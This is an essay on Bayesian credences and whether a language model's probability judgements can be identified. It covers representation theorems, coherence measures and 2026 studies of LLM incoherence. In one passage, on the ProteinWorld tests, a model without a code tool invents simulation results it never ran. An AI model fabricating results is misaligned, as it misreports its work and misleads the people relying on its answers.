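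James Hawthorne and three colleagues argued that the Principal Principle implies the Principle of Indifference, so anyone who defers to known chances would have to accept indifference too. A blog post, *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017), disputes this.

In *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, Lin (2025) proposes norms for the credences an agent should have after receiving evidence, and works backward to the priors that would produce those credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such norm, which requires that credence in the true hypothesis eventually become high and stay high if evidence accumulates indefinitely. This norm would exclude a prior that kept credence at 1/2 however many black ravens were observed, but it would still permit many priors that assign different credences now.

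### Agreement in the long run

The choice of prior may seem less important if people with different priors end up agreeing. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two coherent agents have credence 0 in exactly the same events and observe the same endless stream of data, each must be certain that their credences about the future will become arbitrarily close. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related result in 1982 for hypotheses expressed in a formal language.

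QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates two agents watching a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads. At the start, one has credence 0.11 that the next toss will be heads and the other has 0.89. After 600 tosses, their credences in heads on the next toss differ by about 0.01. But the largest difference between their credences in any event in the whole future sequence is still 0.23, down from 0.99 at the start. Agents can therefore come to agree about the next observation much sooner than they agree about the whole future sequence.

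The theorem fails without the assumption about shared zeros. If one agent is certain that the chance of heads is 0.4 and the other is certain that it is 0.6, both consider every finite sequence of tosses possible, but no sequence will change either's mind. The theorem also depends on countable additivity, which extends the addition axiom to infinitely many propositions. De Finetti rejected this extension because it rules out a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. In such a lottery, the credence that any particular ticket wins has to be 0, so these credences add up to 0, but the credence that some ticket wins is 1.

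Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee progress after a finite amount of evidence. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts and an election with four candidates, two from each party.

| Candidate | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| First party, candidate 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| First party, candidate 2 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
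| Second party, candidate 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second party, candidate 4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The experts' credences that the first party will win are 5/12 and 7/12. Both then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries. The first expert thinks the first party has nominated its weaker candidate, so their credence falls to 1/3. The second thinks it has nominated its stronger one, so theirs rises to 2/3. The same evidence has doubled the gap between their credences, although neither expert ruled anything out in advance or made a mistake in updating.

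Nielsen and Stewart also prove that if Blackwell and Dubins's assumption about zeros is slightly relaxed, an agent must be certain only that the two will either reach consensus or polarize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* attribute another complaint to Gordon Belot, that convergence theorems make Bayesians too confident of their own success. The theorems help explain how scientists with different starting points can come to agree, but they don't determine what anyone should believe today.

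### Whether there is one rational credence

Defenders of uniqueness hold that each possible body of evidence permits exactly one credence in each proposition, while permissivists hold that evidence sometimes permits several. White, who defends uniqueness, argues that if the same evidence permitted both believing and disbelieving a claim, a thinker might as well take a pill that produced one of the two opinions at random. Permissivists can answer that people start with different background opinions, and that a new piece of evidence doesn't oblige them all to adopt the same view immediately. If the polling experts had the same evidence from the beginning, a defender of uniqueness would say that at least one of them started with the wrong credences. It is hard to say which one, but uniqueness can be true even if nobody can state the rule that determines the right credences.

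Settling this dispute would still leave the descriptive question open. A teacher who knows the correct answer to 17 × 24 may not know what a pupil thinks it is. Suppose the surviving records made 0.60 the only rational credence in the claim about Harnby's charter. The probe in the earlier example returned 0.60, but that match would not show that the probe had measured the model's credence. The model might be overconfident, with a credence of 0.92, as its token probabilities suggest. If researchers always attributed the rational credence to a system, they could never discover that it was overconfident.

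It is also unclear whether a model's evidence would be all its training text, only what its weights retain, or the current prompt. And an imperfect system may not be coherent, in which case its credences lie outside the simplex. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match its "true" beliefs.

### Understanding as freedom from arbitrage

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives coherence a more ambitious role. It starts from inferential-role semantics, the theory that an expression's meaning consists in the inferences it licenses. Someone who understands "higher than" will infer from "A is higher than B" and "B is higher than C" that A is higher than C. Dragonevskiy tests such inferences with bets at the model's credences, reading those credences from its token probabilities.

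Under this definition, a model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no trader who bets on at most k logically related propositions can guarantee a profit above ε per unit staked. At k = 2, the trader can bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats. If a model gives a claim 0.7 in English and 0.5 in Russian, the trader sells half a ticket at the English price, buys half at the Russian price and makes 0.10 whether or not the claim is true. At k = 3, the trader can also exploit failures of transitivity, as with "higher than". The definition limits k because checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for large sets of propositions. Dragonevskiy concludes that any bounded system can understand only to a degree.

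The relabelling argument applies to these tests. Coherent credences give no trader a guaranteed profit, so all 24 arrangements of the rain and train credences pass at every k with ε = 0, provided the model gives the same answers in every format. Dragonevskiy concedes that a coherent flat-earther cannot be exploited and that a credence of 0.5 everywhere is coherent. The second concession is true of unrelated claims and their negations, but not of every set of propositions, since four atoms at 0.5 each would add up to 2 instead of 1.

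A definition of understanding can allow for false credences, since a flat-earther can understand the word "flat". A more serious problem is that some relabellings change what a word seems to mean. A model could treat "higher than" as if it meant "lower than" and reverse all related words to match. It would be confident that the valley is higher than the peak, but it would pass every test for the word because it would never violate transitivity or negation. Dragonevskiy accepts that the tests don't cover reference to the world and asks readers to take "understanding" in the title to mean only its inferential part. The definition withstands this objection on that narrower reading, but it cannot identify a model's credences.

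The paper's training experiments also showed that credences can be coherent without being accurate. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on factual questions while penalizing it for any profit that a trader with k = 2 could guarantee. Over four runs, the median profit from bets on a claim and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the runs, accuracy on questions that required transitive reasoning fell to chance. Some of the credences had collapsed to 0.5 everywhere, and others had become extreme and mutually consistent but unrelated to the truth.

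Another experiment added a penalty based on the Brier score for claims whose truth value was known. Eight of ten runs then avoided collapse, and average accuracy on unseen facts was 0.848, against 0.832 for models trained only on the factual questions. The known answers kept the credences close to the truth, but training on those answers changes a model's credences without revealing what they were before.

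## Why choices do not single out credences either

Choices depend on what an agent wants as well as on her credences. Someone who leaves her umbrella at home may think rain is unlikely, or she may not mind getting wet. Bets can reveal differences between agents who are both coherent, but they have the same problem. If one agent will pay up to 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and another will pay at most 0.30, the two may differ in their credences or in what they want.

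An agent's choices depend on both her credences and her utilities, the numbers for how much she values each outcome. Representation theorems are meant to separate these two influences by deriving both from her preferences. If only one set of credences fitted her preferences, a researcher could infer her credences from her choices.

### Ramsey's method

In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey described a way to infer credences from choices without relying on money, whose value to a person depends on how much she already has. He began with an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity doesn't matter in itself to the agent. A typical example is that a particular coin will land heads. Suppose the agent wants a concert ticket, and a researcher lets her choose between getting it if the coin lands heads and getting it if the coin lands tails. If she is indifferent between these gambles,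 her credence in heads is 1/2, because with any other credence she would think one of them gave her a better chance of the ticket.

The researcher can then use the coin to measure her utilities, assigning 1 to the concert ticket and 0 to getting nothing. If she is indifferent between a free dinner and a coin toss between the concert and nothing, the dinner has utility 0.5. If she is indifferent between a theatre ticket and a coin toss between the concert and the dinner, the theatre ticket has utility 0.75. More comparisons like these can make the scale as fine as the researcher likes.

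Once the researcher knows a person's utilities, she can work out the person's credences. Suppose the person is indifferent between the theatre ticket and a gamble that gives them the concert ticket if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. If their credence in rain is x, the gamble has an expected utility of 1 × x + 0 × (1 − x) = x. The theatre ticket has a utility of 0.75, so x = 0.75.

The method assumes that she maximizes expected utility. It also assumes that the coin is neutral, and her gambles can't confirm this. She might think heads more likely but expect to enjoy the concert less after heads, and the two differences could cancel out. To rule this out, the researcher would have to know how she compares two worlds that differ only in how the coin lands, and no gamble gives her that choice.

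### What Savage proved

The American statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known theorem of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He described an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, assigns "wet" to rain and "dry with free hands" to no rain. The theorem applies to an agent who has preferences over all such acts and whose preferences satisfy several axioms. The main ones are:

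- She can rank any two acts, and her ranking is transitive: if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, only the other states affect how she ranks them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- She ranks outcomes in the same order whichever state she is in.
- If she would rather win a prize on rain than on a late train, she would also rather win any other prize on rain.
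- She can divide the states into events so improbable that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference. This requires infinitely many states.

Savage proved that exactly one probability function p then fits her preferences, together with a utility function u that is unique apart from its zero and its unit. She prefers act f to act g exactly when

Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) > Σ p(s)·u(g(s)),

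where the sums run over the states s, or over groups of states in which the outcomes are the same.

No researcher observes preferences over all possible acts. Andrews points to a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that gives a test for a finite list of purchases. The test determines whether the purchases fit some credences combined with some utility function for money that has diminishing returns. Purchases that pass may fit more than one such combination.

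Suppose an agent spends 5 points on tickets that cost 0.50 each, buying six that pay 1 point if it rains and four that pay 1 point if it doesn't. If her utility is the logarithm of the points she receives, her credence in rain is 0.60. If it is the square root, her credence is 0.55. A more cautious agent, whose utility for x points is −1/x, would make the same purchase with a credence of 0.69. Purchases at other prices would distinguish these three agents, but even a complete record of preferences would not rule out every rival explanation.

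### When the value of a prize depends on the state

In 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. The man thinks she is as likely to survive as to die, but money would mean little to him without her, so he would much rather win 100 dollars if she survives than if she dies. If the money is worth three times as much to him when she survives, he will choose between small bets as though his credence in her survival were 0.75. A researcher who assumed that 100 dollars was worth the same to him either way would infer that credence from his choices, although his actual credence is 0.5.

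Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that if credences p fit an agent's preferences, so do any other credences q that are zero in exactly the same states, provided the utilities are adjusted to match. Multiplying the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s) keeps every expected utility the same, because q(s) × p(s)/q(s) = p(s).

For example, let p be 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, and let q be 0.8 and 0.2. The utilities are then multiplied by 0.75 if it rains and by 2 if it doesn't.

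| Option | Original utilities (rain, dry) | Expected utility with credences 0.6 and 0.4 | New utilities (rain, dry) | Expected utility with credences 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize if it rains | 10, 0 | 6.0 | 7.5, 0 | 6.0 |
| Prize if it stays dry | 0, 12 | 4.8 | 0, 24 | 4.8 |
| Smaller prize either way | 5, 5 | 5.0 | 3.75, 10 | 5.0 |

An agent with credence 0.6 in rain can make the same choices as an agent with credence 0.8 who enjoys prizes more on dry days. The two would choose alike from any set of options, so collecting more choices would not help us tell which credence an agent has.

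Savage's axiom that outcomes keep the same order in every state doesn't exclude the second agent. She still prefers a larger prize to a smaller one in either weather, and only the size of the difference changes. We could describe the outcomes more fully, so that "100 dollars as a widower" and "100 dollars with my wife alive" count as different outcomes. The man would then have to rank an act that makes him a widower in the state where his wife survives, because the theorem requires preferences over acts that assign any outcome to any state.

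### Credences and the value of news

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that avoids impossible acts of this kind, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its representation theorem in the 1960s. In their theory an agent ranks propositions by desirability, which is how much she would welcome the news that each is true. The desirability of "it will rain" is the average desirability of the ways it could rain, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

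This theory leaves credences undetermined in another way. Suppose the credences P and the desirabilities des fit an agent's preferences. The following also fit:

P′(X) = P(X) × (c·des(X) + d)

des′(X) = (a·des(X) + b) / (c·des(X) + d)

The constants must meet three conditions. The quantity c·des(X) + d must be positive for every proposition X the agent considers possible, so that no credence becomes negative. It must equal 1 for a necessary truth, so that the credences still add up to 1. And ad − bc must be positive, so that the order of propositions by desirability stays the same.

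Let A have credence 0.5 and desirability 1, and let its negation have desirability −1. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.4 and d = 1, the numbers become:

| Proposition | P | des | P′ | des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Not-A | 0.5 | −1 | 0.3 | −1.67 |
| A or not-A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new credences are still coherent, and the new desirability of "A or not-A" is still the right average, since 0.7 × 0.71 and 0.3 × 1.67 are both 0.5 and cancel out. On one description, the agent is evenly divided about A, while on the other she is fairly confident of the good news but would find the bad news much worse. Her preferences don't determine whether she thinks A more likely than its negation. If nothing is more desirable to her than A or less desirable than not-A, c can take any value between −1 and 1, and every credence in A strictly between 0 and 1 fits.

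The theory does give unique credences if propositions can have arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low desirability. Any value of c other than 0 would then make some credence negative. With c = 0, d must be 1, so P′ is the same as P. But it is not obvious that anyone's desires are unbounded in this way.

A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Probability is real and value is complex* welcomes this leeway as realistic. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory requires only the preferences an agent holds under her current beliefs. In the older theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, she ranks lotteries whose probabilities the researcher states in advance, so there is no comparable uncertainty about her credences.

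### Beliefs that are not probabilities

The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that preferences don't even show that an agent's degrees of belief are probabilities. An agent whose preferences fit the credences P might actually have degrees of belief b(X) = 9P(X) + 1, which run from 1 to 10. If her degree of belief in rain is 6.4, her degree of belief in no rain is 4.6, and the two add up to 11 rather than 1.

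She would choose badly if she used these numbers to maximize expected utility. Suppose instead that she multiplies each utility by her degree of belief in the state, adds up the results and then subtracts the sum of the utilities. With the original utilities from the rain table, the prize if it rains gets 6.4 × 10 − 10 = 54. The prize if it stays dry gets 4.6 × 12 − 12 = 43.2, and the smaller prize gets 6.4 × 5 + 4.6 × 5 − 10 = 45. Each result is nine times the option's expected utility, so she makes the same choices as an ordinary expected utility maximizer. Savage's p is therefore unique only among probability functions, and only if the agent maximizes expected utility.

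One could answer that b and P describe the same state of mind on different scales, like Fahrenheit and Celsius. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the function 1/(1 − P) − 2 also keeps propositions in order of likelihood, but turns credences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 into 0, 0.5 and 8. If all such functions describe the same state of mind, only the order of an agent's beliefs is real. Zynda accepts this conclusion. On his view, it makes sense to say that an agent thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it much more likely.

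Meacham and Weisberg object that the size of the difference between two credences affects how people think. Nobody needs time to decide whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being an alien takes longer. In both cases one proposition may be more likely than the other, so the order of the credences alone doesn't explain why the second choice takes longer. This seems right, and it means that evidence other than the final choice, such as deliberation time, can bear on someone's credences.

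### From representation to belief

Meacham and Weisberg also make the more basic objection that an agent whose preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility for the credences p need not have those credences, even if no other representation fits its preferences. Similarly, a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller without being one.

In their example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem takes only preferences as input, so it still yields his old credences. To reply that such a mind is impossible, a critic would need a further assumption about how beliefs and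 preferences are connected.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption must be either an empirical claim or a definition, and that neither works. As an empirical claim, it conflicts with how people behave. Many people will drive across town to pay 40 dollars for groceries instead of 50, but not to pay 2,285 dollars for a computer instead of 2,295. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people reliably violate the sure-thing principle in experiments. Meacham and Weisberg also argue that, even as an approximation, expected utility theory predicts choices less well than other theories at the same level of abstraction. A more cautious claim is that the theorem would reveal people's credences if they satisfied the axioms, but there is no evidence for this because nobody has found people who do.

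The alternative is to define credences as whatever numbers the theorem yields. Anyone who violates the axioms, including most people, would then have no credences. Everyone else would automatically maximize expected utility, so advice to maximize it would be pointless.

These arguments are convincing against defining credences by choices, but weaker against using choices as evidence of credences. Meacham and Weisberg accept that people tend to stake more on what they are more confident of, though they think everyone knew this before there were any theorems. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also denies that the constructed probabilities must be an agent's degrees of belief. He prefers to derive norms for preferences from Joyce's argument about accuracy. That approach assumes an agent has credences before she chooses, so it leaves open how anyone else could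 discover them.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The simplest remedy for state-dependent utility is to assume that it doesn't occur. This is reasonable when the prize is small and has nothing to do with the event, as when the prize is a dinner and the event is tomorrow's weather. The assumption fails for Aumann's husband, and a researcher can't tell from the choices alone which kind of case it is. Andrews notes that Echenique and Saito also have a version of their test that allows utility to vary with the state. This version can show that some credences fit the choices, but by the argument of Schervish and his colleagues, any others that assign zero to the same events will fit equally well.

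Another remedy is to add judgements of comparative confidence. If the agent in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory reports that A and its negation are equally likely, c must be 0, and her credence in A is 0.5. Joyce used such comparisons in 1999 to obtain unique credences within that theory. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* seeks a theorem whose p would represent the agent's confidence itself, since expected utility theorems don't guarantee this. The researcher then can't rely on choices alone, and has to trust what the agent says about her confidence or find another way to observe it. Comparisons also don't exclude Zynda's numbers from 1 to 10, which put propositions in the same order as the probabilities do.

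The remaining remedy is to prefer the simplest or most natural interpretation, as some theories of belief do. Against Zynda and against Meacham and Weisberg, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* argues that inference to the best explanation favours the expected utility representation. In a blog post about whether language models have beliefs, Wilder argues that bizarre enough beliefs and preferences could rationalize any behaviour. He concludes that attributing beliefs is useful only relative to some standard of what a rational agent would believe and do.

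This is a good answer to Zynda's example, whose decision rule multiplies by inflated numbers and then subtracts the excess. It is less helpful with state-dependent utility. In Aumann's example, the simplest explanation of the husband's bets, that money always has the same value to him and he is confident his wife will survive, is false.

### Choices made by a language model

A researcher can at least offer people prizes that most of them want. Models cannot be paid, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt whether they have preferences at all. A system without preferences could still have credences, as could a Zen monk indifferent to every outcome, but its choices would not reveal them. If a model does have goals, researchers cannot be sure what they are. Fine-tuning may, for instance, have given it the goal of avoiding false statements, or of giving the answer a user seems to want.

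The Harnby model switched at a possible gain of r = 1 point against a possible loss of 1 point. That gives a credence of 0.50 only if the model cares equally about points gained and lost. Suppose instead that losing a point matters w times as much to it as gaining one. At the switching point p × r = (1 − p) × w, so

p = w / (r + w).

The same betting behaviour fits four different credences. With r = 1, the credence is 0.50 if w = 1, 0.60 (the probe reading) if w = 1.5, 0.75 (the stated probability) if w = 3, and 0.92 (the reading from the token "true") if w = 11.5.

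The researcher could use Ramsey's coin to estimate w, by offering the model bets on a fair coin toss. If its credence in heads is 0.5, it will switch at r = w. A switch at r = 3 would suggest that its credence in the claim about Harnby is 0.75. But this assumes that the model gives a wrong bet on medieval history exactly the same weight as a wrong bet on a coin. A model trained to avoid factual errors might weigh them very differently.

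Models do have one big advantage over human subjects, who get tired over hundreds of questions and remember their earlier answers. A researcher can ask a model each question in a new conversation, so that it has no memory of the others, and repeat the question thousands of times. The researcher can also vary the wording and the order of the options to see whether the switching point moves. Andrews suggests that the huge number of possible choice problems, which limits such tests on people, may even be useful with models, because synthetic problems and responses cost so little to generate.

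This largely overcomes the shortage of data that distinguishes real experiments from Savage's theorem, but it does not separate credences from utilities. If the model switched at r = 1 in each of ten thousand fresh conversations, the researcher would know the switching point very precisely but still would not know w.

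## How coherent language models are, and whether belief requires it

Neither coherence nor choices are enough to determine an agent's credences, but coherence might still be necessary for having any. If it were, a researcher could show that a language model has no credences by finding a Dutch book against it. This would be easy, since almost every model researchers have tested violates the probability axioms somewhere.

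Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the models of the time systematically violated the axioms of probability, in ways that resembled human errors. Studies from 2026 cover much stronger models and find that their coherence differs by up to a hundredfold.

### Betting against stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar applied their measure of guaranteed profit to 15 models and 100 stock-days, each one share on one date between August and December 2025. Each model received the share's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and forecast the next day's return. The return could fall into four bins, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. Combining these bins gives 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "below −1" and "not below −1". In the main test, each question went to a fresh session, so no answer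 could influence another. Including all the variations, the study made 365,100 elicitations.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most coherent. A bettor could guarantee an average profit of about 0.002 per unit staked against it, compared with 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. This profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent assignment, so the largest correction needed averaged about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 for Mistral. Rounding doesn't explain even the smaller figure, because the models answered to four decimal places.

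Accuracy varied much less. Brier scores, averaged over the events, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. A forecaster who answered 0.5 to everything would score 0.25, and daily returns are so hard to predict that even an excellent forecaster might not do much better than these models. The rankings by coherence and by accuracy nevertheless had a correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

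Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to study what makes forecasts less coherent. They found that logical links between events were one cause. Asking about two shares jointly as well as separately raised the profit a bettor could guarantee by 0.0024. Extra questions can never lower this profit, so the researchers also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely logic connected them. The guaranteed profit was higher for the more closely connected sets, by about 0.001 when the events concerned two shares and 0.002 when they concerned two days.

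Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases increasing incoherence about tenfold. Telling the model "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made its forecasts significantly less coherent. In one of the two most harmful remarks, the user gave a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The same remark accompanied every question, so a model that moved toward 70% for both an event and its complement would give them probabilities that add up to more than 1.

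When Andrews and Sarkar instead asked about all 14 events in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared.

### Separate chats and single conversations

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar effect with questions about future political, economic and cultural events. It tested Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules. The rules were that two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, that an event should be no more probable than one it implies, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every case should add up to 1. When each question had its own chat, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half the scenarios. When the questions shared a chat, Gemini's rate fell to 10% and Gemma broke a rule in only one scenario.

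Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no persistent representation shared across chats. That is plausible, but the coherence within a chat may be superficial. A model that has just given a claim a probability of 0.7 can read that number and give the negation 0.3, even if 0.7 was arbitrary. This coherence would be better evidence of a settled credence if the first answer were also about the same in every new chat.

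The same study tested updating with ProteinWorld, a set of invented proteins whose properties the prompt describes in full. In one example, four proteins were equally probable at first, and a measurement left only two serious candidates. Bayes' rule gave these two probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma answered 0.643 and 0.357 without a chain of thought and exactly the right numbers with one. A harder version required a simulation. Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly identified the need for one, but without a tool for running code it made up the results. With the tool, its answers were nearly correct.

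In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested whether models update their probabilities consistently with their own assumptions. As Filbry and colleagues describe the design, a model gave initial probabilities for four hypotheses and the probability of the evidence under each, and Bayes' rule then determined what its final probabilities should be. Chen and colleagues call the deviation from this result the information processing gap. Some ways of presenting the evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others produced what looked like a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task. They infer that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong, in which case following them coherently would have carried the errors into the conclusions.

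### One model, two opposite errors

Some incoherence depends on how researchers extract the numbers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers questions directly with probabilities. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied, such as whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They switched off Qwen's chain of thought and read its probabilities both from its first output token and from the figures it stated.

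| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Above 0.5 for both | Below 0.5 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen, stated figures | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |

Qwen's first-token probabilities were usually too low and its stated ones slightly too high. The two methods can't both be measuring the same credences accurately, so at least some of the incoherence must come from the measurement. Jev's violations were about five times what the small differences between its repeated answers would produce. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent when it received all the questions about an item together, but Jev was not.

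### Noise in the measurement

If a model's answers vary at random around coherent credences, averaging enough answers should restore coherence. Averaging made GPT-OSS-120B's answers only slightly more coherent, because 95% of them were the same in all five repetitions.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated random variation from persistent error by asking some questions in three wordings. One item concerned whether a textile plant would close, given conflicting reports from sources that might be careful or careless. A model gave the probability of closure, the probability that one newspaper was careful, and the probability of closure on each assumption about the newspaper. The correct answers satisfy the law of total probability:

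0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Seven models answered such questions in separate calls. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to satisfying the law, with average discrepancies of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had larger discrepancies, of equal size. GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging across wordings would reduce them. Gemini's persisted across wordings and were typically about 7 points for probabilities near 50%.

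Potash found no sign that longer reasoning made answers more coherent. This is compatible with Gemma's improvement in ProteinWorld, because Filbry and colleagues compared reasoning with none, while Potash compared longer reasoning with shorter.

Even persistently incoherent answers don't prove that the underlying credences are incoherent. Zhu and Griffiths draw a parallel with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement in which people imagine a few cases, count them and move the result toward one half to allow for the small sample. Suppose someone considers three outcomes equally likely and imagines ten cases for each judgement. If the adjustment amounts to adding one success and one failure, the average answer for each outcome is (10/3 + 1)/12, or about 0.36. The three answers then add up to about 1.08 on average, and repeating the questions doesn't bring that average down to 1, even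 though the person's credences are coherent.

Jev's probabilities for the three labels also added up to more than 1, averaging 1.14. Qwen's first-token probabilities added up to only 0.71, so the theory can't explain all the incoherence in models.

### Why strict coherence cannot be a requirement

Some of the incoherence is probably real, but people are incoherent too. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

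Careful people violate the axioms as well. Someone who has credence 0.6 that 8,633 is prime is incoherent, because 8,633 is 89 × 97 and so cannot be prime. Avoiding all such errors would require certainty about every truth of arithmetic. Meacham and Weisberg's objection to defining credences by choices therefore applies here too. If only strictly coherent agents had credences, no human would have any, and advice to be coherent would be pointless. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) accepts that models, too, could truthfully report beliefs that don't form a probability distribution.

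We can instead treat coherence as a matter of degree. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane measured incoherence by the loss that a bettor can force on an agent, relative to the size of the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is similar. The philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that people who can't be perfectly coherent still benefit from coming closer to it. For example, if the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain moves halfway to the nearest coherent pair, to 0.575 and 0.475, she halves her guaranteed loss. Her Brier score also improves by 0.00375 whether or not it rains, which is three quarters of the improvement from full coherence.

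Because incoherence comes in degrees, we can say that Mistral Small 3.2 is much less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B without denying that either has credences. But we can't tell from these degrees whether a system can be too incoherent to have credences at all.

### Separate fragments of belief

Another option is to divide an incoherent mind into coherent parts. In a 1982 paper, David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis explained that they belonged to separate fragments, which guided different actions and were never all active at once. Robert Stalnaker also argued that a person can have several belief states, each coherent in itself.

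Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed this idea by treating the information a person can use as dependent on the task. Someone may fail to think of an English word ending in "mt" but recognize at once that "dreamt" is one. The question of whether the person has this information is incomplete unless it specifies the task.

This suits language models well, since a new chat contains nothing from the previous one. On this view, a model could have coherent credences within each conversation without having one coherent set overall. But the theory explains nothing if every prompt creates its own fragment. A chat with one question about an uncertain event yields one number, and any single number from 0 to 1 is coherent. To be informative, the theory has to make predictions, such as that conversations with relevantly similar contexts will produce similar answers. The effect of the remark about coffee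 counts against that prediction, because it is hard to see why mentioning coffee should change which set of beliefs about a share the model uses.

### How much coherence belief needs

Donald Davidson held that a creature can't have beliefs unless they largely fit together. To wonder whether a gun is loaded, for example, someone must have many related beliefs, such as that a gun is a weapon and a fairly durable physical object. No particular one of these beliefs is essential, but without enough of them we would have no reason to say that the thought was about a gun. Lewis also thought that we can attribute beliefs to someone only by finding a reasonable amount of rationality in what they do. This is consistent with his story about Nassau Street, because each fragment of his beliefs made sense of some of his behaviour.

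Davidson and Lewis have a good reason to require some coherence, but it doesn't justify requiring believers to obey every axiom. A state that didn't tend to exclude believing not-P would hardly count as a belief in P. But a state can have that tendency even if the credences in P and not-P don't quite sum to 1. If a model gives a claim 0.60 and its negation 0.45, its answers imply that its credence in the claim is between 0.55 and 0.60, which is precise enough for most purposes.

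Qwen's first-token readings are much less informative. For the label "entailment", they averaged 0.11 for the statement that the label applied and 0.42 for the statement that it did not. The first number suggests a credence of 0.11 in the label and the second a credence of 0.58, so we can't tell whether the model considers the label improbable or more likely than not. Incoherence on this scale is a reason not to attribute a particular credence to the model, at least until another method gives clearer results, but it does not show that the model has no beliefs about anything else.

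### When incoherence is a fault

Requirements of rationality don't apply to a toaster, so it doesn't violate them. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call such things arational, whereas someone with contradictory beliefs is irrational. They argue that these requirements apply to some language models, as they do to people, but not to others.

Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that false beliefs are defective. It is a defect to believe falsely that one is a head chef, but not to imagine it. A model that has only been pretrained has the task of predicting text, so even if its internal states represent the world, a false state that improves its predictions is not defective. They conclude that these states are not beliefs. There is also no reason for the states to be coherent, because the text itself contains contradictions.

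Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can change this by giving the model's internal states the function of being true, which makes them beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so they can't all fulfil that function. Joyce's argument that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate then applies to the model's credences. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that connecting a model to the world through a camera, or training it on text that developers selected for its truth, could have the same effect.

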